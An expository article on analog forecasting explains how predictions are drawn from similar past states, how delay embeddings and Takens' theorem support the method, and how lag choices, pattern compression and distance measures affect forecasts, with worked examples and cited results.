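# Analog forecasting: predicting from similar past states, and how to quantify the uncertainty

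## What analog forecasting is and where it came from

Analog forecasting predicts a system's future from its own record. The forecaster searches the record for a past state that resembles the present one, looks up what came next, and predicts that something similar will follow. Meteorologists did this with paper weather maps before they had computers. Climate scientists, ecologists and statisticians now do it with sea temperatures, animal populations and soil moisture. The method needs no equations for the system, only a long enough record of it. It differs from the "forecasting by analogy" of business textbooks, in which an analyst predicts the sales of a new product from those of a similar older one.

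### The simplest version

The past states open to the search form the library, and the present state is the target. An analog is a library state close to the target. Its successor is whatever followed it after the chosen lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. With a single analog, the method takes four steps:

1. Record the state of the system at regular intervals, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, together with the quantity to forecast, $y_1, \dots, y_N$.
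2. Compute the distance $D(x^*, x_j)$ between the target $x^*$ and every library state whose successor is already in the record.
3. Find the library state $x_i$ with the smallest distance.
4. Issue $y_{i+\tau}$, the value recorded $\tau$ steps after the analog, as the forecast.

Zhao and Giannakis (2014), in *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels*, call this conventional analog forecasting. As a formula it is

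$$\hat{y}_{\tau}(x^*) = y_{i+\tau}, \qquad i = \underset{1 \le j \le N-\tau}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; D(x^*, x_j),$$

where "argmin" means the index $j$ that makes the distance smallest. The usual distance is the Euclidean one, the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of numbers. The $x$'s and $y$'s may be different things: a forecaster can look for analogs among maps of sea temperature and read off soil moisture.

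Suppose a lake's monthly temperature anomalies (departures from the average for the time of year) are 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 0.6, −0.3, −0.8, 0.1 and, this month, 0.7 degrees. The closest earlier value to 0.7 is 0.6, which was followed by −0.3, so the forecast for next month is −0.3. If this month's anomaly were 0.8 instead, the closest earlier value would be 0.9, which was followed by 1.4, so a difference of 0.1 degrees this month would change the forecast by 1.7 degrees.

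Zhao and Giannakis object that the forecast jumps in this way and that it uses only one past state, although others nearby surely carry information too. In the lake example, the matched states also differ in direction, since the earlier 0.6 came while the water was cooling and the present 0.7 comes while it is warming. If the forecaster matches two months at a time, the recent pair (0.1, 0.7) is closest to (0.2, 0.9), and the forecast becomes 1.4. Embedding vectors are based on this idea of matching short stretches of history instead of single moments.

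### Why a record should contain analogs at all

A state, strictly speaking, is a list of numbers complete enough to fix what the system does next. A dynamical system consists of all the possible states, which together make up its phase space, and a rule that carries each state forward in time. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, write the rule as a differential equation,

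$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}),$$

so that the present state alone determines how the system is changing. Someone who knows $\mathbf{f}$ can calculate the future from it. An analog forecaster does without $\mathbf{f}$ and looks up cases in which the same rule has already run its course from a similar starting point.

Such cases exist because of recurrence. An ergodic system, roughly one whose long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started, eventually returns arbitrarily close to a state it has been in before, though this can take a very long time. It helps that many systems, once any initial disturbance has died away, stay in a small part of phase space called the attractor. The library then has to cover only the attractor, not the far larger space of states that never occur.

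According to Platzer and colleagues, the method works only if similar states have similar futures, the library contains states close to the target, and the system that produced the library follows nearly the same rule as the system being forecast. This last condition can fail when the library comes from a climate model with errors, or when the climate has shifted since the record began.

Chaos limits the first condition. In a chaotic system, two almost identical states drift apart until they have no more in common than two states picked at random. This takes roughly the Lyapunov time, and Platzer and colleagues hold that analog forecasting can work only at lead times shorter than that. Beyond it, even a nearly perfect analog ends up far from what actually happens.

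Zhao and Giannakis point out that the Lyapunov limit applies to the full state, and that particular quantities have limits of their own. Some quantities can therefore be predicted much further ahead than the full state. McDermott and Wikle (2015), in *A Model-Based Approach for Analog Spatio-Temporal Dynamic Forecasting*, define a long-lead forecast as one beyond the reach of deterministic numerical weather models, which they put at about ten days, and they report that skilful forecasts are sometimes possible a year ahead. The ocean changes much more slowly than the atmosphere, and Pacific temperatures influence rainfall over North America months later. Average soil moisture around mid-May may therefore be partly predictable from the previous November's data, even though the weather on a given day in May is not.

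In practice, nobody observes the full state either. A temperature map of the North Pacific surface can have around ten thousand grid points and still leave out the currents and temperatures below. Zhao and Giannakis warn that two nearly identical surface maps can therefore come from states that are far apart on the attractor and have quite different futures. The standard answer is Takens' theorem, which shows how lagged observations can make up for missing variables.

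### From one number to a distribution

The single-analog method yields a point forecast, which is one value with no indication of how far off it might be. A predictive distribution gives a probability to each possible value or range of values. Platzer and colleagues treat every analog forecast as a distribution, in which each successor receives a probability equal to its analog's weight. A single analog therefore puts all the probability on one value. For the lake, equal weights on the analogs 0.6 and 0.9 would put half the probability on −0.3 and half on 1.4. The mean is 0.55, a value that followed neither analog, and someone who saw only the mean would not know that the two successors were far apart.

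The successors' spread does not cover everything the forecaster is unsure of, since the number of analogs and their weights are themselves guesses. Bayesian statistics deals with this by giving unknown quantities probability distributions too. The prior is the distribution of an unknown before one looks at the data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards; the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data under each possible value. Say a forecaster starts out thinking that two, five and ten neighbours are equally plausible, and the past record turns out to be twice as probable under five as under either of the others. The posterior probabilities are then a quarter, a half and a quarter. To forecast, one averages the three resulting predictive distributions with those weights, which gives the posterior predictive distribution. For a general parameter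 $\theta$,

$$p(y_{\text{new}} \mid \text{data}) = \int p(y_{\text{new}} \mid \theta, \text{data})\, p(\theta \mid \text{data})\, d\theta .$$

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the probability in a posterior or posterior predictive distribution. The accuracy of that figure depends on the model, so forecasters still have to check how often real outcomes fall within the range.

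### Map matching, symmetry and D-Day

Forecasters in London were using analogs by the early 1920s. Lewis Fry Richardson described their routine in the preface to *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). Observing stations telegraphed their readings to the head office, which plotted them on a large map. The forecaster then used an index compiled by Colonel E. Gold to find earlier maps that looked similar. The atmosphere's past served as "a full-scale working model of its present self". Richardson was sceptical of this method because astronomers do not predict the planets from past arrangements, which never recur exactly, and he saw no reason to expect weather maps to repeat more closely. British forecasts at the time reached about three days ahead.

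Richardson wanted to calculate the weather from the laws of physics, but this went badly at first. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) describes his one worked example, which gave a pressure rise of 145 hectopascals in six hours at a place where the pressure had hardly changed.

McDermott and Wikle trace analog forecasting to Ludwig Weickmann's "points of symmetry" of 1924, which they describe as a search through old weather maps for a match. Edward Lorenz, later famous for his work on chaos, had described the method differently in his master's thesis, *An Investigation of the Value of Symmetry in Forecasting* (1943). According to Lorenz, Weickmann laid a station's pressure curve over the same curve reversed in time. Where the two nearly coincided, pressure after a certain date had retraced, in reverse order, the pressure before it. A forecaster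 who recognized such a turning point early could use the preceding weeks to predict the coming ones. This method uses past data, but it looks for a mirror image rather than a similar earlier state.

The symmetry method also failed when Lorenz tested it on five-day mean pressures at eight American stations over thirty winters. Symmetries lasting at least four intervals, or twenty days, on either side of the turning point numbered 40.9 per station on average, compared with 41.9 expected by chance. A looser definition produced enough symmetries for fairly regular forecasts, but again about as many as one would expect from pressures in random order. Walker (1946), in *On periods and symmetry points in pressure as aids to forecasting*, came to the same view after finding that artificial random series with the day-to-day persistence of real pressure produced just as much symmetry as the atmosphere.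 Similarly, a striking analog in a long record is of little use until someone has worked out how often such a resemblance would occur by chance.

The best-known advocate of map matching was Irving Krick, one of the American forecasters for the Normandy landings of June 1944. According to Fleming (2004), in *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day*, the American team's analog forecast favoured 5 June, when landings would have been a disaster, while British forecasters, with the Norwegian Sverre Petterssen among them, urged delay. In the popular version, Krick's analogs found the break in the weather that let the invasion go ahead. Fleming relies heavily on the memoir of Petterssen, who was not a neutral witness. The wind is stronger evidence against landing on 5 June, because it blew at force six to seven in the Channel that day and force four was enough to swamp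 landing craft.

In a more recent study, which the American Meteorological Society has summarised, Anders Persson finds that the analog system predicted a real change in the large-scale flow, but he still judges the invasion forecast "Overoptimistic". A single forecast, however important, is weak evidence about a method.

### Eclipse and survival

Computers made Richardson's approach practical. Lynch writes that a Princeton group ran four one-day forecasts in 1950 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and that each took about a day to compute. Regular computer forecasts began in 1958, and their useful range grew by roughly a day per decade. Forecasters had less and less reason to use analogs to predict the next day's weather.

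Lorenz returned to analogs in 1969, this time to measure how predictable the atmosphere is. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, a later MIT thesis, explains that if two past states nearly match, one can treat the second as the first plus a small error and watch the error grow. Lorenz found no truly good match in five years of data, but the approach remained in use, and Zhao and Giannakis date analog forecasting itself from this study. Around the same time, the US Navy's Fleet Numerical Weather Central (FNWC) was replacing single analogs with composites of several in its long-range forecasting, according to a technical note it wrote after September 1969.

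The method lasted longest where physical models were weak. Lynch wrote in 2007 that seasonal forecasts from such models had shown no significant skill for Europe. Zhao and Giannakis reported in 2014 that even the best parametric statistical models, which assume a particular form of equation, generally did worse than persistence at predicting slow changes in the North Pacific. Persistence is the assumption that nothing will change. These results explain why people kept trying analogs, though they don't show that analogs do better. McDermott and Wikle cite seasonal forecasting work from 1978 onward.

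They also cite downscaling, which turns the coarse output of a climate model into local weather by finding past days with a similar large-scale pattern and using the weather recorded at a particular place on those days. Outside meteorology, George Sugihara and Robert May published an influential version in 1990 that averages the states that followed several of the most similar past states. Ecologists have used libraries of histories in a similar way.

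### What the forecaster has to choose

All these versions share the four steps above but carry them out differently. For the lake, the analyst first chooses the embedding, which is how many past months to match and how far apart they should be. The analyst then chooses how to measure the distance between states. This is simple with a single thermometer, but with maps the analyst must decide whether the same warm patch a little further east counts as a close match or a poor one. Using too few neighbours makes the forecast erratic, while using too many brings in months that were not much like the current one. The neighbours' weights determine how quickly an analog loses influence as it gets less similar.

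The forecaster also chooses which library to search. A long simulation offers more candidates than the observed record but contains the model's errors, and old observations may describe a lake that has since changed.

McDermott and Wikle note that forecasters have often chosen the embedding length and the number of neighbours by hand or by a rule of thumb, and have typically left uncertainty about these choices out of the uncertainty they report. With their Bayesian analog model, McDermott and Wikle try to include it in the forecast.

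## Building embedding vectors from a record

Matching two months instead of one changed the lake forecast because the second month showed whether the water was warming or cooling. The ambiguity of a single value is easier to see in a tide, where past values repeat exactly.

### Same value, different direction

Suppose a harbour gauge records the water level every hour and a half, in metres above or below average, and a full tide takes twelve hours:

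0, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose a tide gauge now reads 1. The next reading is 2 on a rising tide and 0 on a falling tide. Past readings of 1 from both tides match the present perfectly, so a longer record won't help the forecaster choose between them. Averaging the two next readings gives 1, a value that never follows a 1. If the forecaster adds the previous reading to each state, the rising state becomes (1, 0) and the falling state (1, 2), and each has only one successor. The previous reading indicates the direction of the flow, which the gauge does not measure.

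In general, an embedding vector of length $q$ and lag $h$ is

$$\mathbf{x}_t = (x_t,\; x_{t-h},\; \dots,\; x_{t-(q-1)h}).$$

The tide example has $q=2$ and $h=1$. Zhao and Giannakis describe the change as one from "snapshots" to "videos". They add that lags can be useful even when one snapshot fixes the state, because the distance between two vectors then depends on both where the system is and how it has been moving.

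### Takens' theorem

Two readings are enough for this tide, but a more complicated system may need more. Floris Takens showed in 1981 how many are sufficient in an idealised case. Let $s_t$ be the full state, let $F$ be the rule that carries it one step forward, and let $g$ be the measurement, so that $s_{t+1}=F(s_t)$ and $x_t=g(s_t)$. The theorem has four conditions:

- The possible states form a smooth, bounded surface (a compact manifold) with $d$ dimensions.
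- The rule $F$ is deterministic and smooth, and so is its inverse.
- The measurement $g$ is smooth, and the pair $(F,g)$ is generic. This excludes special cases, such as a gauge that gives the same reading whatever the state.
- The embedding is long enough: $q > 2d$.

Different states then have different embedding vectors. If $\Phi$ is the map from states to vectors, the vectors follow the rule $S = \Phi \circ F \circ \Phi^{-1}$, which is the original rule $F$ in new coordinates. An analog forecaster only needs $S$ to exist, not to write it down, because identical vectors must then have the same future.

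The factor of two is needed to avoid crossings, where two different states have the same embedding vector, as the rising and falling tides did when the forecaster had one reading. Two curves on a sheet of paper often cross, and shifting one slightly only moves the crossing. In three dimensions, a slight shift separates them. A curve has one dimension, so three is the first whole number above $2d$.

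Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli refined the result in 1991. In their version, $q$ must exceed twice the attractor's box-counting dimension, a measure of size that need not be a whole number. The attractor of Lorenz's system of three equations has a dimension of about 2.06. In *On the convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours algorithm*, Śpiewak (2026) points out that Takens' condition requires seven lags for this system and the refined condition requires five, yet the usual numerical test stops at three.

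One reason is that prediction can work with a smaller $q$ than reconstruction requires. *Prediction of dynamical systems from time-delayed measurements with self-intersections* (Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak, 2022) proves a version of a 1998 conjecture that, for a typical measurement, $q$ only has to exceed the dimension of the probability distribution that describes where the system spends its time. That is at most half of what the embedding theorems require. Crossings can remain, but the probability of landing exactly on one is zero.

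With a finite library, targets near a crossing are also a problem. Suppose the forecast is the average of the successors of all vectors within distance $\varepsilon$ of the target. Barański and colleagues show that the share of states for which these successors are badly scattered shrinks at least about as fast as $\varepsilon^{\,q-D}$, where $D$ is the attractor's box-counting dimension. For Lorenz's system with three lags ($q = 3$), the exponent is about 0.94, so halving the radius nearly halves this bound.

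### What real records do to the guarantee

These theorems assume exact measurements of a single unchanging system, and the prediction result also assumes an unlimited number of them. Noise makes vectors that should be distinct hard to tell apart, and each bad reading appears in $q$ vectors. A short record may contain no earlier vector close enough to the current one to reveal its future, even though the theorem still gives every vector a definite future. Garland's doctoral thesis, *Prediction in Projection* (2018), concludes that no experimenter can guarantee a correct reconstruction on theoretical grounds, however carefully they choose the lag and the length. Even checking the condition on $q$ is hard, because the attractor's dimension is usually unknown and estimating it generally requires embedding the data first.

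Outside forcing breaks a different assumption, that the rule governing the system stays fixed. If the rule keeps changing, the same recent history can lead to different futures. Jaroslav Stark extended the theorems to forced systems in 1999, according to *Practical data-driven flood forecasting based on dynamical systems theory* (2020). Periodic forcing is easier to handle. *Data-Driven Modeling and Prediction of Non-Linearizable Dynamics via Spectral Submanifolds* (2022) explains that one can sample the system once per cycle, always at the same phase, and apply the original theorems to those samples. Searching for analogs of this November only among earlier Novembers is a looser use of the same idea. Sampling by phase doesn't help with a steady trend such as a warming climate, which has no cycle.

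### Choosing the lag and the length

In theory, almost any lag works except one that matches a cycle in the system. For the tide, a lag of eight readings fails because it gives (1, 1) on both the rising and the falling side. Because this tide is symmetrical, a lag of four also fails, giving (1, −1) on both sides.

With real data the lag matters much more. If the gauge took a reading every minute and the forecaster used a lag of one, the rising and falling vectors would be (1.00, 0.99) and (1.00, 1.01), a difference that a few centimetres of measurement error would hide. This problem is called redundancy. If the lag is very long, the earlier reading in a chaotic system has almost nothing to do with the present one, which is called irrelevance. Garland illustrates both problems with the Rössler system, a set of three equations whose attractor is known. With two coordinates and a lag of one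 step, the reconstruction looks like a noisy line. At 30 or 46 steps it resembles the true attractor, and at 341 it is a ball with traces of structure. Without the true attractor for comparison, it would be hard to choose between 30 and 46.

An old rule is to take the first lag at which the series is uncorrelated with its own past. For the tide this is two readings, or a quarter of a cycle. Correlation misses nonlinear relationships, so the more common choice is the first minimum of the mutual information,

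$$I(h) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the bins into which $x_t$ and $x_{t-h}$ fall. It measures how much one reading reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. Some series have no minimum, and the original argument for the rule covers only two coordinates. Other researchers prefer to choose the total span, roughly $q \times h$, to match some natural timescale of the system. Garland did not find this to be more important than the separate choices when forecasting.

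For the length, the usual method is the false nearest neighbours test, which Matthew Kennel, Reggie Brown and Henry Abarbanel introduced in 1992. It finds the nearest neighbour $\mathbf{x}_j$ of each vector $\mathbf{x}_i$, adds one more lag to both, and counts the neighbour as false if

$$\frac{|x_{i-qh}-x_{j-qh}|}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert} > R,$$

with $R$ often set to 10 or more. The rising and falling 1s in the tide are false neighbours at $q=1$, because their distance jumps from 0 to 2 when the previous reading comes in. The analyst increases $q$ until few false neighbours are left. With noisy data "few" usually means under 10%, an arbitrary threshold. In Garland's measurements of computer performance the share rarely fell below even 20%.

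Until recently nobody had proved what this test converges to. Śpiewak shows that for long, noise-free series from sufficiently chaotic systems, and with a large enough $R$, it typically returns a length between the dimension of the probability distribution and $d+1$. That is too short for Takens' theorem, which people usually cite to justify the test. But it is long enough for the prediction result above, which justifies using the test for forecasting except in a borderline case where the dimension is a whole number. The proof does not establish how long the series has to be.

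Tan, Algar and colleagues (2023) stress in *Selecting embedding delays* that the best settings depend on the task. A lag that works well for estimating an attractor's dimension may work poorly for forecasting.

### Forecasting with only two lags

Garland and Bradley (2015), in *Prediction in Projection*, tested how much of the full procedure a forecaster needs. They compared single-analog forecasts from a "full" embedding, whose length came from the false neighbours test, with forecasts from just two lags. Their data included 659 series from 22-variable and 47-variable versions of Lorenz-96, a simple simulated atmosphere in which variables sit around a circle of latitude. They also recorded how efficiently a processor ran two programs, one a few lines long and the other a large compiler. The first 90% of each series served as the initial library and the rest as the test.

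The score is the average error divided by the average error of a persistence forecast on the library, so a score below 1 means the forecast beats persistence. For forecasts one step ahead, with the lag set at the first minimum of the mutual information, the embedding with two lags scored 0.391 on the 22-variable system and the full embedding scored 0.441. On the 47-variable system, both scored about 1. Changing the lag made far more difference than changing the embedding's length. The best lag cut the two-lag score on the larger system from 0.985 to 0.115.

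The next table gives each method's score at its best lag. Each cell lists the score with two lags first, then the score with the full embedding. Lower scores are better. The scaling changes with lead time, so scores can only be compared within a cell.

| Series | 1 step ahead | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, 22 variables | 0.073 / 0.137 | 0.066 / 0.033 | 0.050 / 0.003 |
| Lorenz-96, 47 variables | 0.115 / 0.325 | 0.116 / 0.218 | 0.068 / 0.075 |
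| Short program | 0.063 / 0.049 | 0.046 / 0.018 | 0.028 / 0.007 |
| Compiler | 1.471 / 1.239 | 0.396 / 0.369 | 0.101 / 0.093 |

Two lags clearly give better one-step forecasts of the simulated series than the full embedding does. At longer lead times the full embedding does better on everything except the 47-variable system, sometimes by a wide margin. Garland and Bradley expected something like this, since a longer vector contains more of the system's history, and they present the two-lag method as one for short-term forecasts.

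The 47-variable result is also weaker evidence than it looks. The attractor has a dimension of about 19, so by the theorem's standard a full embedding would need at least 38 lags. The "full" one had ten, so the comparison is between two incomplete embeddings. Garland and Bradley suggest that short vectors do well because they pick up less noise. But the simulated series had no measurement noise, and on the real measurements the longer vectors did better once each method had its best lag. Garland and Bradley also found the best lags from the test errors, which a forecaster can't do in advance.

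Still, the experiments are good evidence against treating $2d+1$ as a minimum for forecasting. They also suggest that the vector's length should depend on the lead time, so a single length set by a rule of thumb may not suit every forecast.

### Combining several embeddings

Another option is to average the forecasts from several embeddings. A record of several variables allows many embeddings, because each variable can be included or left out at each lag. With $n$ variables at $l$ possible lags each, counting lag zero, and the latest value of the target always included, there are $2^{nl-1}$ combinations. Nine variables at five lags each give about 18 trillion.

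In *Forecasting high-dimensional dynamics exploiting suboptimal embeddings*, Okuno, Aihara and Hirata (2019) split the training record into parts and run an evolutionary search of this space on each part. The search repeatedly alters the best embeddings found so far and keeps the improvements. From each search they keep a few good embeddings that differ from one another in at least three entries. They then rank all of these by their error on the whole training record and average the forecasts of the best $k$, choosing $k$ separately for each lead time.

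The flood-forecasting dataset used to test this method had 1,460 time points, with river levels at the target site and three sites upstream and rainfall from five gauges. At 24 hours, the method's root-mean-square error was 0.349, compared with 0.363 for a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, and 0.373 for multiview embedding, an earlier way of combining embeddings. At six hours, multiview embedding was better, with an error of 0.060 compared with 0.068 for this method. The embedding that did best on the training data was often not the best on the test data, which is a good reason not to rely on a single embedding.

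Multiview embedding did better than this method on simulated data with heavy noise, and the search did not always help on low-dimensional systems such as Rössler's. Okuno and colleagues also found that their procedure selected longer embeddings for longer lead times, consistent with Garland and Bradley's results. McDermott and Wikle also average over embedding lengths, but by putting a prior on $q$.

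### From maps to an embedding matrix

A map of sea temperature has thousands of values, and stacking several months of maps multiplies them. Most of the values are nearly redundant, since neighbouring patches of ocean warm and cool together. Forecasters therefore describe each map as a mixture of a few fixed patterns. The usual patterns are empirical orthogonal functions (EOFs), which come from a principal component analysis of all the maps in the record. The first EOF is the single pattern that accounts for the most variance, the second accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

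Suppose four stations lie in a row from west to east, and the two leading patterns are $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, meaning warm everywhere, and $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, meaning warm in the west and cool in the east. This month's anomalies are (3, 2, 0, −1). Multiplying the anomalies by each pattern, station by station, and summing gives coefficients of 2 and 3. Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the results gives (2.5, 2.5, −0.5, −0.5), which is close to the original but omits the differences within each pair of stations.

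For a map $\mathbf{x}_t$ and a matrix $\boldsymbol{\Psi}$ with one pattern per column, the coefficients are

$$\boldsymbol{\beta}_t = (\boldsymbol{\Psi}'\boldsymbol{\Psi})^{-1}\boldsymbol{\Psi}'\mathbf{x}_t .$$

EOFs are orthonormal, so for them this reduces to $\boldsymbol{\Psi}'\mathbf{x}_t$, the multiplication in the example. Count data need other patterns, which a nonnegative factorisation can provide.

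McDermott and Wikle then apply the lags to the coefficients instead of the raw maps. Their embedding matrix $\mathbf{B}_t$ has one row per pattern and one column per time. The first column holds the present coefficients, and each further column goes another $h$ steps back, so the entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is

$$(\mathbf{B}_t)_{ik} = \beta_{i,\,t-(k-1)h}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, q .$$

If the coefficients at the four stations were (1, 1) last month and (0, −1) the month before, then with $q=3$ and $h=1$

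$$\mathbf{B}_t = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

When the matrix is read from right to left, the top row shows the whole region warming, and the bottom row shows the warmer water moving from east to west. A good analog is an earlier period whose matrix looks like this one. According to the 2020 flood-forecasting paper, Ethan Deyle and George Sugihara extended the embedding theorems to several variables in 2011, so mixing patterns and lags this way has some theoretical support.

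McDermott and Wikle use 12 patterns to represent Pacific maps with 3,132 points, so four months of maps shrink from 12,528 numbers to 48. They fix the lag at one month because a long enough run of consecutive months includes all the months that a larger lag would include. The two choices are still not equivalent, because a distance that treats all columns alike also counts the months in between, which mostly repeat each other since the ocean changes slowly.

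### Looking for analogs in the forcing

McDermott and Wikle build the matrix from Pacific sea temperatures, which they call the forcing, and use it to forecast soil moisture in Iowa, which they call the response. To forecast May 2005 six months ahead, they find earlier sequences of sea-temperature maps that resemble those from August to November 2004, then look up the soil moisture that followed each one.

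The ocean affects rainfall after a delay, so Pacific sea temperatures in November may predict soil moisture in May better than the soil's own recent past does. Sea temperatures are also more practical to use because the record is monthly. The soil-moisture series has values only for April and May of each year, which leaves no month-by-month trajectory to match.

The theorems offer less support here than they do for a variable that forecasts itself. A record can reveal the state of a whole system only if every part of the system leaves some trace in it. Iowa's soil has little if any effect on the Pacific, so two nearly identical ocean histories could occur above wet soil in one year and dry soil in another. If the soil's initial wetness still matters six months later, the ocean record won't show it. One remedy is to compare both variables and use a weighted average of the distances,

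$$\gamma\, d_{\text{forcing}} + (1-\gamma)\, d_{\text{response}}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1 .$$

McDermott and Wikle tried this version too, and at six months it did slightly worse overall than using the ocean alone.

### What the discarded patterns might contain

The 12 sea-temperature patterns account for about 72% of the variance, and the forecaster discards the other 28%. This is harmless if the remainder is noise. But EOF analysis ranks patterns by how much of the variance in sea temperature they account for, which may have little to do with how useful they are for predicting soil moisture in Iowa. The first 12 could therefore miss a small patch of warm water that shifts the storm track.

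Tan and colleagues describe a related objection to shortening delay vectors with principal components: the analysis captures only linear correlations, so dropping the minor components can remove important nonlinear ones. Zhao and Giannakis cite a simplified model of the atmosphere that jumps chaotically between regimes. Reduced versions built from principal components fail badly to reproduce those jumps, while versions built from patterns that account for the order of events succeed.

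McDermott and Wikle also test patterns computed from sea temperature and soil moisture together, including canonical correlation patterns, chosen by how strongly the two variables are related. Nonlinear compression could also be used for the forcing, whose coefficients only have to identify good analogs. It is less useful for the response, because the forecaster has to turn the predicted coefficients back into a map, and a nonlinear method may not have a unique way to do that.

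Compressing the response also limits what the forecast can show. McDermott and Wikle describe soil moisture in each Iowa district with five patterns and assume that the rest is noise with no dynamics. A wet area that no combination of the five patterns can produce will therefore be missing from the predicted map, even if the analogs are perfect.

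## Measuring how alike two trajectories are

After representing the present and the past as embedding vectors or matrices, the forecaster calculates a single number for the distance between the present and each past period. The closest past periods become the analogs. Two sensible distance measures can lead to different years being chosen from the same library, and so to different forecasts.

### Euclidean distance

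Most analog forecasters have used Euclidean distance. For a target matrix $\mathbf{B}$ and a library matrix $\mathbf{C}$ it is

$$d(\mathbf{B},\mathbf{C}) = \lVert \mathbf{B}-\mathbf{C}\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(B_{ik}-C_{ik})^2},$$

where $i$ runs over the patterns and $k$ over the months. Every entry counts equally, which causes trouble when the entries have different units or when some of them have nothing to do with the forecast.

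Suppose a forecaster describes a lake by its temperature anomaly in degrees and its water level in centimetres, and this month's state is (1, 10). One past month had (−1, 11) and another had (1, 14). Their distances from this month are 2.2 and 4, so the closest analog is a month when the lake was cold instead of warm. If the forecaster records the level in metres, the distances become 2.0 and 0.04, and the second month is closer.

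The usual remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This is less obviously right for EOF coefficients, which already share a unit. The first pattern varies most, so it dominates the distance if the coefficients are not divided, but dividing them gives the twelfth pattern as much weight as the first, even if the twelfth is mostly noise.

Irrelevant coordinates are harder to deal with. Suppose one coordinate matters for the forecast, and a good analog matches the target on it exactly while a poor one is two standard deviations off. Their squared distances then differ by 4. Ten irrelevant coordinates, each independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, would add about 20 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 9. That variation can easily outweigh the difference of 4, so many poor analogs will rank ahead of good ones.

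### Weights tuned to the forecast error

If some coordinates matter more than others, the distance can give each its own weight:

$$d(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{s})^2 = \sum_i G_i\,(r_i-s_i)^2 .$$

D. B. Murray showed in 1993 that well-chosen weights can reduce forecast errors. Fraedrich and Rückert (1998), in *Metric adaption for analog forecasting*, added a way to find them automatically. They normalise the coordinates, set every $G_i$ to 1, and repeat these steps on the training half of the record:

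1. For each state, find the two nearest neighbours, leaving out any that are close to it in time.
2. Check which of the two would have given the better forecast.
3. For each coordinate, compute the average squared difference between the states and their nearest neighbours, $\langle f_i^2\rangle$, and between the states and their better neighbours, $\langle b_i^2\rangle$.
4. Multiply $G_i$ by $\langle f_i^2\rangle / \langle b_i^2\rangle$.

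If the nearest neighbours have a squared difference of 0.04 on some coordinate and those that forecast better have only 0.02, closeness on that coordinate is associated with good forecasts, so its weight doubles. The procedure stops when ten rounds reduce the training error by 3% or less, and the forecaster keeps the weights with the lowest training error.

Fraedrich and Rückert tried this on four chaotic systems, using 10,000 points from each. They compared the results with a demanding baseline, the best Euclidean forecast they could get from all the coordinates or any subset of them.

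| System | Error to be reduced | Reduction on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Hénon map | Share of forecasts that go wrong by 0.1 standard deviations or more within five steps | 64% |
| Lorenz's three equations | Squared error summed over 25 steps | 29% |
| Ikeda map | Squared error summed over five steps | 11% |
| Mackey–Glass equation | Squared error five steps ahead | 8% |

Some coordinates ended up with weights close to zero, so the method also shortens the embedding. Noise of up to 5% of the Hénon system's standard deviation made little difference. But the update rule has no check for whether a change that helps a few states harms the rest, and on the Ikeda map it passed a good set of weights without settling there. When the lead time was beyond the limit of predictability, the weights fluctuated and the error did not fall.

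Those last two problems matter for long-lead forecasts. The simulated systems supplied 5,000 training states for fitting six or eight weights, but the Iowa soil-moisture record has 94 years, and four months of 12 patterns would need 48 weights. With so few years and such a weak signal, the procedure could easily fit the weights to chance features of the record.

### Comparing the direction of motion

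Two states can be equally far from the target but not equally useful for predicting its future. One might lie slightly ahead of the target on the same path, so that its future is nearly the same apart from a small timing error. The other might lie on a nearby path that soon diverges from the target's. Zhao and Giannakis use a measure called a cone kernel to favour the first kind.

They estimate each state's velocity from the difference between consecutive embedding vectors. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the velocity of the target $\mathbf{y}$, $\mathbf{v}$ the velocity of the library state $\mathbf{x}$, and $\boldsymbol{\omega}=\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{x}$ the displacement between them. The quantity that replaces squared distance is

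$$L_\zeta(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\omega}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\,\sqrt{(1-\zeta\cos^2\theta)(1-\zeta\cos^2\eta)},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, $\eta$ is the angle between $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and $\zeta$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At $\zeta=0$ the angles have no effect. Near 1, the measure shrinks sharply when the displacement points along the direction of motion.

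For example, suppose the target is at (0, 0), moving right at speed 1, and $\zeta$ is 0.995. A library state at (1, 0) with the same velocity has $L = 0.005$, while one at (0, 0.5), also with that velocity, has $L = 0.25$. The first state is twice as far from the target in ordinary distance, but its $L$ is fifty times smaller. Dividing by the speeds also magnifies distances where the system moves slowly and makes the result independent of units.

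Zhao and Giannakis tested the measure on a simulated atmosphere with six variables, in which the jet stream switches irregularly between flowing freely and being blocked by mountains. They searched 10,000 daily states for analogs and tested the forecasts on another 5,000. With a single analog and $\zeta=0$, forecasts were about as good as with Euclidean distance, so dividing by the speeds did not help by itself. Setting $\zeta=0.995$ made the forecasts clearly better. In the one trajectory they plot, the Euclidean analog stays close to the truth for about 360 days and the cone-kernel analog for about 480. Averaging several analogs improved the forecasts more than changing the distance did.

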